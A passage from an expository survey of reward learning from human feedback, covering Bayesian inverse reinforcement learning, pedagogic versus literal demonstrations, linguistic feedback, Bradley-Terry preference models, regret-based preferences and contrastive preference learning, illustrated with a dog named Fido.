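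COACH doesn't infer a reward function, so if the house moves, Fido has to learn the new route from fresh feedback. A learner could combine the two ideas by assuming that each piece of feedback equals the advantage plus noise, with the advantage computed from a candidate reward and the policy the learner was following at the time:

R̂ = argmin over R of Σᵢ (fᵢ − A_R(sᵢ, aᵢ; πᵢ))²

Like policy matching, this method uses least squares but belongs with the policy-based methods. Metz and colleagues explored something similar when simulating feedback. They rated behaviour by how far it fell short of an expert's values, so the standard stays fixed instead of changing as the learner changes.

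### Feedback in longer and more open tasks

More recent work supports the idea that feedback depends on the learner but does not settle how. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists the learner's current policy among the influences on feedback, along with the task and the person's knowledge, and notes that even a demonstration can be a response to what the learner has just done. Policy-dependent feedback could explain some of the inconsistency Ji and Chen found in people's scores.

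Feedback to chatbots is often much less informative than the feedback in these experiments. *Feedback by Design* (2026), a study of how people correct conversational agents, found that users often signalled dissatisfaction without indicating what to do next. Several said they struggled to explain what was wrong with a response, and one rarely gave feedback at all. When Fido has two ways to leave the gate, he can infer from being punished for one that he should take the other. A chatbot that learns only that its answer was bad can rule out that answer, and perhaps others like it, but a vast number remain.

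## Bayesian inference and teachers who teach on purpose

When the evidence fits many reward functions, a learner can assign a probability to each one the teacher might have, instead of choosing one, and update these probabilities with each signal. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) applied this idea to demonstrations.

Researchers also use the word "Bayesian" for models of a teacher who chooses demonstrations based on what the learner will infer from them. This is separate from Bayesian inference over rewards, because a learner can assign a probability to every possible reward and still assume that its teacher is just doing the task rather than teaching.

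### A probability for every reward

Write D for the teacher's signals. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a reward R after seeing them:

P(R | D) = P(D | R) P(R) / P(D)

P(R) is called the prior, P(D | R) the likelihood, and P(R | D) the posterior. For the likelihood, Ramachandran and Amir use a softmax over action values, much as MLIRL does. P(D) is the same for every reward, so if the prior is flat, the most probable reward is the one with the highest likelihood. MLIRL therefore finds the peak of a flat-prior posterior but does not compute the rest of the distribution.

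The rest of the posterior can matter as well as its peak. In the ten-walks example with a flat prior, the posterior for the flowerbed reward peaks at −1.7, but its mean is −2.2, and 95% of the probability lies between −5.4 and −0.2. It is lopsided because an owner who hates trampled flowers could still slip once, while one who likes trampling them would be unlikely to take the path nine times. The large-sample interval of −3.8 to +0.4 extended past zero because it assumes a symmetrical curve.

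A prior that favors small rewards can also give a finite estimate when she takes the path all ten times, a case where maximum likelihood gives none. With a Gaussian prior of mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the most probable value is −1.35.

Ramachandran and Amir suggest matching the prior to the task. A Gaussian or Laplace prior suits tasks where most states hardly matter, and a U-shaped one suits tasks with a few valuable goals. They also warn that the posterior often has several peaks. In one of their examples, an expert keeps returning to the same few states, and a high reward in any of three states would explain this behavior. Reporting only the tallest peak would omit the other two explanations.

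Calculating the posterior exactly is infeasible with many states, so Ramachandran and Amir sample from it with a random walk called PolicyWalk. Each step proposes a small change to the reward and accepts or rejects it according to how the posterior changes. The algorithm recomputes the policy only if the change makes some other action better than the one the policy chooses, and it starts from the old policy, which is usually almost right. Their proof that the walk converges quickly treats the softmax's denominator as a constant, although the denominator depends on the reward, so the proof covers a simplified likelihood. In tests on random problems with 10 to 1,000 states, the method estimated rewards more accurately than an earlier algorithm by Ng and Russell, and its policies lost less value.

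### When the most probable reward gives bad advice

Suppose Fido discovers a shortcut from the gate to the house through the vegetable bed. The path is worth 1, as before. The house is worth 2, so the shortcut is worth 2 if his owner doesn't mind about the vegetables. If she minds a lot, stepping on them has a reward of −4 and the shortcut is worth −2.

Fido thinks both equally likely at first. He then watches her come home three times, and she takes the path twice and the shortcut once. With β = 1, the numbers are:

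| Reward for stepping on the vegetables | Likelihood of the three walks | Posterior | Value of the path | Value of the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (doesn't mind) | 0.053 | 55% | 1 | 2 |
| −4 (minds a lot) | 0.043 | 45% | 1 | −2 |
| −1.8 (posterior mean) | | | 1 | 0.2 |

The shortcut is worth only 0.2 on average, so a learner that acts on the mean reward correctly takes the path, while one that acts on the single best reward takes the shortcut.

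Ramachandran and Amir prove that this works in general. For any fixed policy, the value is a weighted sum of the rewards, so averaging the value over the posterior gives the same result as computing it with the mean reward. The best policy for the mean reward therefore has the smallest expected loss. The theorem applies to a learner that has to commit now. If Fido could easily find out more, such as by waiting for another walk, that might be better than either route.

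The mean is also sensitive to extreme hypotheses. With a hypothetical penalty of 4, Fido should avoid the shortcut whenever the chance that she minds is above 25%. With a penalty of 40, the threshold falls to 2.5%, so exaggerated penalties in the prior will make Fido timid.

Some designers want more caution than they get from using the mean. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) approximates the posterior by fitting a simpler distribution to it, and can then choose a policy by its average result in the worst cases. If the chance that Fido's owner minds were only 10%, the shortcut would be worth 1.6 on average but −2 in the worst tenth of cases, so a learner that considers only that worst tenth would stay on the path. The method also uses the posterior to decide where the expert should start the next demonstration.

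A learner can keep a posterior without putting a policy in the likelihood. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) does this for models that score partial chains of reasoning. It uses a weighted group of reward models, each representing one hypothesis. Keeping a posterior therefore doesn't determine whether a method belongs with policy likelihood or with regression.

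### Choosing what to show

To teach someone what "even number" means, you could give the examples 2, 2 and 2, or 2, 18 and 202. If you drew three even numbers at random from a finite list, with repeats allowed, both sets would be equally likely. But anyone who saw the first set would probably think you meant "the number 2". *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) uses this example to introduce a model of teachers who choose demonstrations that rule out other interpretations.

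Write j for a whole demonstration. The model has one likelihood for a person who is doing the task and another for a person who is showing it:

Doing: P(j | R) = Π_t π_R(a_t | s_t)

Showing: P(j | R) ∝ [ P_doing(j | R) P(R) / Σ_R′ P_doing(j | R′) P(R′) ]^α

The bracket in the second line is the posterior of a learner who thinks the teacher is just doing the task. The teacher prefers demonstrations that make this posterior high for the true reward, and α sets how strongly. At α = 0 she picks demonstrations at random.

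The probability of doing something depends only on the policy for the true reward, while the probability of showing it also depends on the policies for all the other rewards the learner might be considering. This is a bigger change than the one in SABL, where the teacher reacts to whether an action was correct without considering what the learner will conclude.

#### One round of the recursion

Suppose Fido's owner wants to teach him whether he may walk on the lawn. She can take him home across the lawn or along the pavement, and both take equally long. If the lawn is allowed, she has no reason to prefer either when she is simply going home. If it is forbidden, she takes the pavement 95% of the time. A literal learner assumes she is doing the task, and a pragmatic learner assumes she is showing it. With α = 2 and both rules equally probable at first:

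| Route | Doing: lawn allowed | Doing: lawn forbidden | Literal learner's belief that it is allowed | Showing: lawn allowed | Showing: lawn forbidden | Pragmatic learner's belief that it is allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawn | 50% | 5% | 91% | 87% | 2% | 98% |
| Pavement | 50% | 95% | 34% | 13% | 98% | 11% |

Each stage uses the results of the previous one. The literal learner's 91% is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.05). An owner who allows the lawn compares the 91% she would get by crossing it with the 34% she would get by taking the pavement. She squares both, which gives her a probability of crossing of 0.909²/(0.909² + 0.345²), or 87%. The pragmatic learner applies Bayes' rule to the showing columns. It learns more from the pavement than the literal learner does, because an owner who allowed the lawn would probably have crossed it to show that it was allowed.

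This formula leaves out the task rewards a teacher gives up in order to teach. With α = 1, an owner who forbids the lawn would walk on it 12% of the time, more often than when she isn't teaching. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2021), in *Communication in Action*, use a later version in which the teacher weighs the task's rewards against the improvement in the learner's beliefs.

### Do people show things differently?

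In the first experiment of *Showing versus Doing*, 59 people moved around a grid with three possible goals. The researchers told one group to reach a given goal and the other to show a partner where it was. Any route that reaches the goal reveals its position, but some routes reveal it sooner. Someone who sets off to the right, for example, might be heading for the goal in the lower right corner, so going up first is a clearer way to indicate the goal above it.

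For the two goals where the route made a difference, people who were showing took the clearer route on an average of 1.82 of 3 trials, compared with 1.05 for people who were just doing the task. For the third goal, the model predicted no difference, but the people who were showing changed direction more often. Ho and colleagues suggest that these people wanted to make their final approach look more direct.

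In the second experiment, three colours of tile could each be safe (0 points) or dangerous (−2 points), which makes eight possible reward functions. All 58 participants knew which colours were safe. Half also knew that a partner would learn from watching them and use that knowledge in a different grid, and that the partner's points would add to their own bonus.

People who were only doing the task took efficient routes to the goal, while people who were showing it visited a greater variety of safe colours and stayed on coloured tiles when they could have used white ones. They also revisited tiles more often, 1.38 times on average compared with 0.10 for those only doing the task. This makes sense as teaching, because every extra step onto an orange tile would lose more points if orange were dangerous. Both groups won about the same number of points.

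#### How much the learner gains

Ho and colleagues gave the demonstrations to MLIRL, which assumes that the teacher is just doing the task. MLIRL still recovered the true weights more accurately from showing than from doing, whether the demonstrations came from people or from the models. The researchers let it give a positive weight only to the goal tile. Without that restriction, it might have explained the loops by giving orange tiles a positive weight.

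*Communication in Action* measured the benefit for human learners. New participants watched one of 464 demonstrations from the second experiment and judged each colour safe or dangerous. The researchers told half of them that the demonstrator was trying to communicate. Watching a showing demonstration multiplied the odds of a correct judgment by 1.5, and being told about the intention multiplied them by 1.14. An observer who would otherwise be right 80% of the time would be right about 86% of the time with the first effect alone and about 82% with the second alone.

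Being told raised people's confidence about as much as watching a better demonstration did (3.6 points versus 3.3), but improved their accuracy much less. There was no sign that it hurt people who watched someone merely doing the task. People may interpret demonstrations more flexibly than the formula does, or the effect may have been too small to detect.

### Guessing wrong about the teacher

A pragmatic learner reads more into each demonstration, so it has more to lose if the teacher had no such intention. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human*, prove a ranking that holds for any task in which the person and the learner share a payoff U:

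U(showing, pragmatic) ≥ U(showing, literal) ≥ U(doing, literal) ≥ U(doing, pragmatic)

The proof has three steps. First, the pragmatic learner responds as well as possible to a teacher who is showing, so replacing it with a literal learner can't help. Second, showing is at least as good as doing when the learner is literal, because the teacher assumes a literal learner. Third, the literal learner responds as well as possible to a person who is just doing the task.

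Suppose Fido later reaches another lawn. Crossing it earns a reward of 3 if lawns are allowed and −1 if they are forbidden, so he should cross if he thinks the chance they are allowed is above 25%. The literal learner crosses regardless of which route its owner took, because even after seeing its owner take the pavement, it puts that chance at 34%. The pragmatic learner crosses only if its owner walked on the lawn.

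| Average payoff | Owner was doing | Owner was showing |
|---|---|---|
| Literal learner | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pragmatic learner | 0.73 | 1.30 |

Milli and Dragan conclude that the literal assumption is safer, because a literal learner with a teacher who teaches on purpose (1.00) does at least as well as a pragmatic learner with a teacher who doesn't (0.73). But that comparison changes both the teacher and the learner. A designer can choose only the learner, and so should compare the numbers within a column. There, wrongly assuming a literal teacher lowers the result by 0.30, and wrongly assuming a deliberate one lowers it by 0.28. In this example, the pragmatic learner does better if the teacher is teaching on purpose more than about 48% of the time. The theorem doesn't show which mistake does more harm for a given teacher.

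#### Tests on real demonstrations

The evidence from real people poses a harder problem for the pragmatic learner. Milli and Dragan used the demonstrations from Ho and colleagues' tile experiment to test how well both learners could identify the true reward function among eight. As expected, the pragmatic learner did worst with people who were only doing the task. It also did slightly worse than the literal learner with people who were showing, although the difference was not statistically significant. The pragmatic learner did better than the literal learner with simulated teachers who followed the showing model exactly.

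One reason is that not everyone in the showing group taught on purpose. The showing model described only 70% of them better than the doing model. When Milli and Dragan simulated such a mixture, the pragmatic learner's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points, to 90%, while the literal learner's hardly changed. The pragmatic learner still did better than the literal one in this simulation, so people must also depart from the model in other ways.

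The obvious remedy is a better model of people. Milli and Dragan tried one that mixed showing and doing, which predicted the demonstrations far better, and the learner's guesses got no better. They then constructed a case in which the model that predicts better infers worse. There are two possible rewards, A and B, and three possible signals. The data contain nine signals:

| Signal | Times sent under A | Times sent under B | Model 1: probability under A, B | Model 2: probability under A, B |
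|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 2 | 0 | 2/3, 0 | 2/3, 0 |
| x₂ | 1 | 2 | 1/3, 1/3 | 1/3, 2/3 |
| x₃ | 0 | 4 | 0, 2/3 | 0, 1/3 |

Model 1 makes the data four times as probable as Model 2 does, mainly because it gives x₃ a high probability under B. That doesn't help a learner, since x₃ can only mean B under both models. Only x₂ is ambiguous. Given x₂, the probability of B is one half under Model 1 and higher under Model 2, and B was correct two times out of three. Over the whole data set, Model 2 gives the true rewards a probability of 0.148 and Model 1 gives them 0.125.

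This is a difficulty for the policy-likelihood objective in general. Choosing the teacher model that makes people's signals most probable can lead to worse estimates of what they want, even though it is a natural way to choose.

#### The case for reading more into actions

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, defend the pragmatic learner by showing a limit of the literal one. In the lawn example, even an owner who never makes a mistake can't convince a literal learner that the lawn is forbidden. Seeing the owner take the pavement raises the learner's probability that the lawn is forbidden from 50% to at most 1/(1 + 0.5), or 67%, because an owner who allows the lawn also takes the pavement half the time.

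Their own example is a robot that helps a person to build one of two shapes from blocks. Two blocks are already in place, and the person and the robot will each add one. The "wide" shape (the name is only for convenience here) needs both new blocks at the side, while the "mixed" shape needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. If the robot's initial probability for wide is b, then after the person puts a block at the side a literal robot raises it to at most

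2b / (1 + b)

With b = 20% this is 33%, so the robot puts its own block on top and builds the wrong shape. If the person starts with a block on top instead, the wide shape can no longer be built. So a person who wants the wide shape has no move that will get it.

A pragmatic robot infers that a person who puts a block at the side wants the wide shape, because someone who wanted the mixed shape would have put a block on top to make that clear. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning is enough for the best possible teamwork when every goal has its own distinguishing action and signalling carries no penalty.

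The robot becomes certain only as the person becomes perfectly rational. Under the formulas, a block at the side raises the probability of the wide shape to 71% if the person's β is 5, but only to 31% if it is 1. Both figures assume b = 20% and β = 1 for the literal robot the person has in mind.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac answer Milli and Dragan by arguing that a pragmatic robot gives the person more control even if its model of the person is inaccurate. The block example only partly supports this. Suppose b = 20% and people never make mistakes but don't try to signal either. The literal robot builds the right shape 80% of the time, failing everyone who wants the wide one. The pragmatic robot, if it trusts its model completely, succeeds only 60% of the time, because half of the people who want the mixed shape start at the side. These people could learn to start on top, but nothing would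 help the people the literal robot fails. The argument therefore depends on whether people adapt to the robot, but Lazarski and Fernández Fisac tested their method in simulation. In Ho and colleagues' experiments with praise, most people did not adapt to a learner that misread them, at least within a short lesson.

### Teaching in ordinary language

People mostly teach each other by talking. In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020) studied what a learner can get from unrestricted chat messages. They paired 208 people as teachers and learners for a ten-level game. The learner had eight seconds per level to collect coloured shapes worth between −10 and 10 points. Only the teacher could see these values, and after each level the teacher wrote to the learner.

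In 63% of levels, the teacher commented on what the learner had just done, as in "Keep it up excellent". In 34% the teacher described the objects, as in "I think Yellow is bad", and in 6% the teacher said what the learner should have done. Teachers described objects more often early on and shifted to praise as their learners improved.

#### Regressing sentiment on features

The artificial learner turns each message into two things. A standard program for sentiment analysis scores how positive it is, which gives a number ζ. A small classifier and a list of words then work out which features the message is about, which gives a vector f whose entries sum to 1. For praise, f describes what the learner has just collected. For a description, it picks out the objects mentioned. The learner assumes that

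ζ = f · w + noise

where w holds the value of each kind of object. It starts with a Gaussian prior for every weight, with mean 0 and variance 25, assumes a noise variance of 0.5, and updates the whole posterior after each message.

Suppose the message is "The light-blue squares are high valued", with a sentiment of 13. The estimated value of those squares rises from 0 to 12.7, and its standard deviation falls from 5 to 0.7. Suppose instead the learner has collected equal numbers of two kinds of object and hears "Keep it up excellent", with a sentiment of 17. Both estimates rise to 16.3, but the standard deviation of each falls only to 3.6, because the learner knows the average of the two values quite precisely but has little idea how they differ.

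Sumers and colleagues call their method an analogue of IRL. In the terms used here, it is direct reward regression with a posterior, since the predicted sentiment doesn't depend on any policy. This is harmless in their game because the learner chooses one of 124 possible collections at each level and its score is the sum of the collected items' values, so it has no loop to exploit.

#### Literal and pragmatic listeners

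The "literal" version of this learner uses only the sentiment it detects. The "pragmatic" version adds two rules of thumb about how helpful people talk. If a message such as "pink circles" has no detectable sentiment, the learner assumes that it is positive. The learner also lowers its estimates for everything the teacher didn't mention, assuming that people mention what is worth having. Sumers and colleagues wrote these rules by hand rather than deriving them from a model of the teacher's reasoning, so "pragmatic" has a looser meaning here than it does for Milli and Dragan.

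They then recruited 148 new teachers to train three artificial learners live. The third learner was a neural network trained on the earlier human games to predict values directly from messages. Scores are percentages of the highest possible score, averaged over the ten levels.

| Learner | Replayed messages | Live teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Literal | 30.6 | 34.7 |
| Pragmatic | 38.2 | 42.8 |
| Neural network | 25.3 | 35.0 |
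| Human | | 44.3 |

The pragmatic learner scored an estimated 7.8 points higher than the literal one (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 12.9) and came close to the human learners, who had the advantage of seeing their scores. Its extra rules helped most with descriptions. In a separate test that used only descriptions, drawn from many teachers, it scored 58 and the literal learner scored 41.

In this game, unlike in the tile experiment, inferring more from the teacher's signals clearly helped with real people. The rules assume only that the teacher talks about what matters, whereas the recursive model assumes she has calculated what the learner will infer. Sumers and colleagues chose the size of the penalty for unmentioned objects by trying different values, so it may suit this game better than others.

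More recent systems combine language with other signals or use it to express what they have inferred. *QuickLAP* (2025) treats a person's words as uncertain evidence about the reward and combines them with physical corrections to a robot in a single Bayesian update. The words can clarify what a correction was for. *Inferring the Unspoken* (2025) introduces a benchmark in which an agent sees a few demonstrations and has to apply an unstated preference, such as liking apples washed before eating, to a new instruction. In its method, the agent puts the inferred preference into words before planning, so researchers can check whether it understood the preference separately from whether it can act on one.

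## Comparisons between two behaviours

Comparing two behaviours requires less of a teacher than rating or demonstrating one, because she needs neither a rating scale nor the ability to perform the task. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used comparisons to train neural networks that controlled simulated robots and played Atari games. Its method has since become the standard way to learn a reward from comparisons.

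### A reward from pairs of clips

Three processes run side by side:

1. The learner acts, and ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts its policy to collect more of the reward that the current reward function predicts.
2. The system picks pairs of clips from this behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and shows them to a person. She prefers one, calls them equally good, or says she can't compare them.
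3. Supervised learning adjusts the reward function to fit all the comparisons so far, leaving out those she couldn't make.

The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, connects the reward function to her answers. Write R(σ) for the sum of the rewards in a clip σ, and σ¹ ≻ σ² for the event that she prefers the first clip. Then

P(σ¹ ≻ σ²) = exp(R(σ¹)) / (exp(R(σ¹)) + exp(R(σ²)))

The learner looks for the reward function with the lowest cross-entropy loss:

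loss(R) = −Σ [ μ₁ log P(σ¹ ≻ σ²) + μ₂ log P(σ² ≻ σ¹) ]

If she picked the first clip, μ₁ is 1 and μ₂ is 0. If she picked the second, the values are swapped. If she called them equal, both are ½.

Suppose Fido's owner compares videos of two complete walks home. The undiscounted rewards total 2 for the path and 1.5 for the flowerbed route, so under the model she picks the path with probability 62.2%. When she does, the update raises the fitted rewards along the path and lowers those along the flowerbed route, in proportion to the 37.8% probability of the other choice. Zeng and colleagues' algorithm for demonstrations makes a similar update, but it lowers the rewards for behaviour produced by the learner's own policy instead of those in a rejected clip.

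A person who is briefly distracted can pick the wrong clip even when the choice is obvious. If the clips' total rewards differ by 10, the Bradley-Terry model gives this mistake a probability of about 1 in 22,000, so one mistake adds about 10 to the loss. Christiano and colleagues therefore assume that 10% of answers are random, which limits the loss from one mistake to about 3. They also fit several reward functions to different samples of the comparisons and ask people about the pairs on which these functions disagree most, although this made learning worse in some tasks.

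With 700 comparisons, the learners nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robotics tasks. Results on Atari were more mixed, even with 5,500 human comparisons. A one-legged robot also learned to do backflips without a hand-written reward function, using 900 comparisons made in under an hour.

Two results were better than expected. Robots trained on 1,400 simulated comparisons did slightly better than robots trained on the true reward. In the racing game Enduro, learners trained on people's comparisons beat a standard algorithm trained on the game's score, because people tended to favour any progress towards overtaking a car. In both cases, the fitted reward seems to have credited behaviour that leads to reward later.

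This method maximises a likelihood, as the policy-likelihood objective does. But its loss contains no policy, and in that way it is like least squares on ratings. The learner's policy affects which clips the person sees, but not the probability of each answer under the model.

### The softmax with two options

The Bradley-Terry model is a softmax over two options. Maximum-entropy IRL also gave the path a probability of 62.2% when two routes led home. Adding a third route, through a second exit from the flowerbed, lowered the path's probability to 45.2% and gave each flowerbed route 27.4%. The odds of the path against either flowerbed route stayed at 1.65 to 1, so a learner that compares only two of the routes can ignore the third.

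This assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives, meaning that the odds between two options don't depend on what else is available. The assumption can fail when a person has three options, as with the second, identical flowerbed beside Fido's gate, and it can also fail when she only ever sees two at a time.

Suppose the owner can't decide between a quick walk that crushes one tulip and a slow walk that spares them all, and picks each half the time. A third video shows the quick walk again, but half a second faster. Between the two quick walks, she picks the faster one 95% of the time, since nothing else is different. Odds multiply under Bradley-Terry, so odds of 19 to 1 between the quick walks and 1 to 1 between the original quick walk and the slow one imply that she will prefer the faster quick walk to the slow one 95% of the time. But half a second is unlikely to decide whether she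 accepts a crushed tulip, so she would probably still pick each about half the time. No three scores can fit all these answers, because people compare similar things more reliably than different ones and the model assumes the same amount of noise for every pair.

#### Signals as choices from a set

Jeon and colleagues call their account of signals as choices "reward-rational choice". Besides the set C of options, it needs a grounding function ψ, which translates each option into robot behaviour. The probability of choosing option c is then

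P(c | R, C) = exp(β R(ψ(c))) / Σ_c′ exp(β R(ψ(c′)))

where the sum runs over all the options in C. If an option could stand for several behaviours, the formula uses their average reward.

| Signal | Options | Behaviour that each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two clips | The clip itself |
| Demonstration | Every possible trajectory | The trajectory itself |
| Switching the robot off | Press the button, or do nothing | Stopping there, or carrying on as planned |
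| Praise or punishment | Praise, or punish | What the robot did, or what the person had expected |
| Instruction | Everything the person could say | Any trajectory that fits the words |

A larger set of options can make a choice more informative. In one of Jeon and colleagues' examples, a robot has to reach a goal without going over a rug. If a person compares two routes that both end at the goal, their answer is evidence about the rug but not about the goal. A demonstration of the same route is evidence about both, because the person could also have chosen a route that missed the goal.

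The number of options also explains why comparisons need no planning. For a demonstration, the sum in the denominator covers every trajectory the person could have chosen, and computing it is about as hard as finding the policy, whereas for a comparison the sum has only two terms. Jeon and colleagues also mention a version that scores each option by its optimal action value instead of its reward, which makes the inference depend on the policy again, even with only two options.

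### Judging the decision instead of the reward

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) that people don't judge short clips by summed reward. In one of their examples, a robot takes two steps in each of two clips, with a reward of −1 per step. It walks towards its goal in one clip and away from it in the other. Both clips total −2, so a Bradley-Terry model based on summed reward predicts that people will be indifferent.

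Their alternative is that people prefer the clip with less regret, meaning the one that departs less from the best possible behaviour. For a candidate reward R, write V* and Q* for the values under the optimal policy. Then

regret(σ) = Σ_t [ V*(s_t) − Q*(s_t,a_t) ]

P(σ¹ ≻ σ²) = 1 / (1 + exp(regret(σ¹) − regret(σ²)))

Each term is the negative of an optimal advantage. COACH assumes similar feedback, but it compares an action with the learner's current policy rather than the optimal one.

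In Fido's world, the two models can disagree about a pair of one-step clips. Suppose Fido has strayed into the flowerbed. He can stay where he is, or step out onto the porch and crush another row of flowers, for a reward of −0.5. The first clip shows him stepping out, and the second shows him on the porch, turning back towards the gate.

| Clip | Reward | Best value available, V* | Value of his action, Q* | Regret |
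|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps out of the flowerbed | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Turns back from the porch | 0 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

Under summed reward, the owner prefers the clip of Fido turning back 62% of the time, because no flowers are damaged in it. Under the regret model, she prefers the clip of him stepping out 82% of the time, because he started in a bad place and took the best step he could, whereas in the other clip he was one step from the house and walked away.

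If moves always succeed and there is no discounting, the intermediate values cancel and the regret of a clip becomes

regret(σ) = V*(s_start) − ( R(σ) + V*(s_end) )

So the regret model also counts how good the clip's starting and ending situations are. It gives the same answer as summed reward for two clips that start in the same place and both run to the end of the task. The two models can give different answers for fragments, such as Christiano and colleagues' clips of one or two seconds, and when luck matters. A clip of someone buying a lottery ticket and winning has a high total reward, but it also has positive regret if buying the ticket was a bad decision.

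V* and Q* depend on the candidate reward, so the likelihood again depends on the policy that reward induces, and evaluating it requires planning. Knox and colleagues reduce this computation by preparing a set of policies in advance and recording how much of each feature every policy accumulates from each state. For any new reward weights, they use these records to calculate each policy's value and take roughly the highest as V*. This method requires the reward to be a weighted sum of features.

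### What people preferred in a delivery game

To find out which model describes people better, Knox and colleagues recruited workers online and taught them a game in which a van drives around a 10 × 10 grid. Reaching the destination earns $50 and hitting a sheep loses $50. Each move costs $1, or $2 on brick. The grid also has coins to collect and roadblocks to avoid. Each worker practised driving the van, then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short clips. After removing people who had misunderstood the game, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

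On held-out answers, the average cross-entropy loss was 0.57 for the regret model, 0.62 for the summed-reward model and 0.69 for a coin toss. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 57%, 54% and 50% for the answer a person chose. The regret model predicts better, but both models leave most of the variation in people's answers unexplained.

A second analysis doesn't depend on the exact formula. Among pairs with the same difference in summed reward, people tended to prefer the clip in which the van's situation improved more (rank correlation of at least 0.3), so they were considering where the clips started and ended.

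The regret model also needed fewer comparisons to produce near-optimal driving. With between 18 and 91, it did so more often than the summed-reward model, and with 181 or more, both always did. These results include a second batch of pairs that the researchers collected specifically to improve the summed-reward model's performance. Without that batch, its policies were worse than driving at random.

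### When the learner mistakes advantage for reward

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) explains why systems based on summed reward work so well even if people judge by regret. The summed-reward and regret models both add up one number per step and put the difference between the two sums into the same logistic function. When a learner fits one number to each action, the comparisons therefore don't determine whether those numbers are rewards or advantages. If the person judges by regret, the numbers approximate the optimal advantage, but the learner treats them as rewards.

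Using the optimal advantage as the reward does no harm when the fit is perfect. In Fido's original world, the optimal advantage is 0 for taking the path, going in and stepping out of the flowerbed, −1 for crossing the flowerbed, and −1.5 for turning back. The highest total reward Fido can get from any state is therefore 0, and he gets it by acting optimally at every step. Even a learner that considers only the reward for its next action behaves optimally, so the discount factor no longer matters. Every trip back to the gate loses 1.5, so there is no positive reward cycle.

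However, comparisons between clips of equal length don't determine where zero is. Adding 1 to every number adds the same amount to both clips, so the predictions don't change. Taking the path and going in are then worth 1 each, and turning back is worth −0.5. The learner in the corridor got stuck with these same numbers, and a patient Fido would likewise walk back and forth between the gate and the porch forever. Subtracting 1 from every number instead makes every step's reward negative, so Fido will prefer the quickest way to end the task, even if it is a bad one.

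The mistake is therefore harmless if the highest fitted number in every state is 0. Including clips that continue after the task has ended, with a reward of 0 for each extra step, can bring the highest number closer to 0. A clip in which Fido goes in early then contains fewer fitted numbers than one in which he is still outside, so a shift changes the predictions. In 30 small grid worlds, this moved the highest number in each state closer to 0, but not all the way.

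Knox and colleagues then measured how much the remaining error mattered. In 1,080 runs, they compared a learner that took the action with the highest fitted number to one that planned as if the numbers were rewards. The two performed differently in only 75 runs, and in 73 of these the researchers' rule correctly predicted the better learner. According to the rule, if the best loop has a positive total, the planner never finishes, which hurts it in tasks that should end and helps it in tasks that shouldn't. If every loop has a negative total, the planner always finishes, with the opposite effects.

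A standard reinforcement learner needed less experience when it treated the fitted advantages as reward than when it used the true reward, because advantages already contain information about what happens later. This could partly explain why Christiano and colleagues' robots did slightly better with a learned reward than with the real one, but it can't be the whole explanation, because that result came from simulated answers based on summed reward.

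### Learning the policy without a reward

If comparisons reveal the optimal advantage, the learner may not need a reward function at all. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, use the soft values of maximum-entropy IRL, under which an action's advantage is proportional to the logarithm of its probability:

A*(s,a) = α log π*(a|s)

Here α is a temperature, the inverse of β. Substituting this into the regret model gives

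P(σ¹ ≻ σ²) = exp(α Σ_t γᵗ log π(a¹_t|s¹_t)) / [ exp(α Σ_t γᵗ log π(a¹_t|s¹_t)) + exp(α Σ_t γᵗ log π(a²_t|s²_t)) ]

The learner adjusts the policy π directly to maximize the probability of the person's answers. It does no planning and needs no reward function or model of how the world works.

If α = 1 and there is no discounting, the formula compares the probabilities that the policy would make all the choices in each clip. Suppose the policy gives the two actions in the first clip probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, and those in the second clip 0.5 and 0.4. The products are 0.72 and 0.20, so the predicted probability that the person prefers the first clip is 0.72/0.92, or 78%.

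The 78% would stay the same if both products were halved, so the policy could move probability to actions that appear in neither clip without increasing its loss. Hejna and colleagues prevent this by multiplying the sum for the rejected clip by a number λ between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.5, the original products give 62% and the halved ones give 53%, so moving probability away from the actions in the clips now increases the loss.

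Contrastive Preference Learning (CPL) is a policy-likelihood method that does not use an explicit reward. Log π serves as an implicit reward, as it does for a cloned policy. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method for language models, is the special case of CPL in which the two clips being compared are each one step long and start from the same state.

Hejna and colleagues compared CPL, on six simulated robot-arm tasks, with a method that first fits a reward to the comparisons and then trains a policy on it. When the learners received object positions directly and each clip appeared in only one comparison, CPL did better on five of the six. With camera images and equally few comparisons per clip, the two methods were about level on most tasks, but CPL trained in 10.2 hours instead of 16.5 and had less than a quarter as many parameters. A program generated the answers in these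 tests from estimated regret, which is how CPL assumes preferences are formed.

The results varied when the answers came from real people. On one data set for a hopping robot, CPL scored 109 and the reward-based method scored 89. On one for a walking robot, CPL scored 48 and the reward-based method scored 72. Hejna and colleagues suspect that the answers for the walking robot didn't follow the regret model because they came from one person who had planned a set of rules beforehand.

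### What the person has to know

The regret model assumes that a person can recognise the best behaviour when she sees it. She therefore has to know how the world works, which is a strong assumption if the learner is meant to find better solutions than people can.

*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) shows what can go wrong with the example of a robot looking for treasure on a grid. A person wrongly believes that a robot leaving the left edge reappears on the right, close to the treasure, so she prefers a clip in which it moves left. A learner that uses the regret model with the correct grid dynamics, and assumes that she knows them too, can explain her choice only by wrongly inferring a large reward at the left edge.

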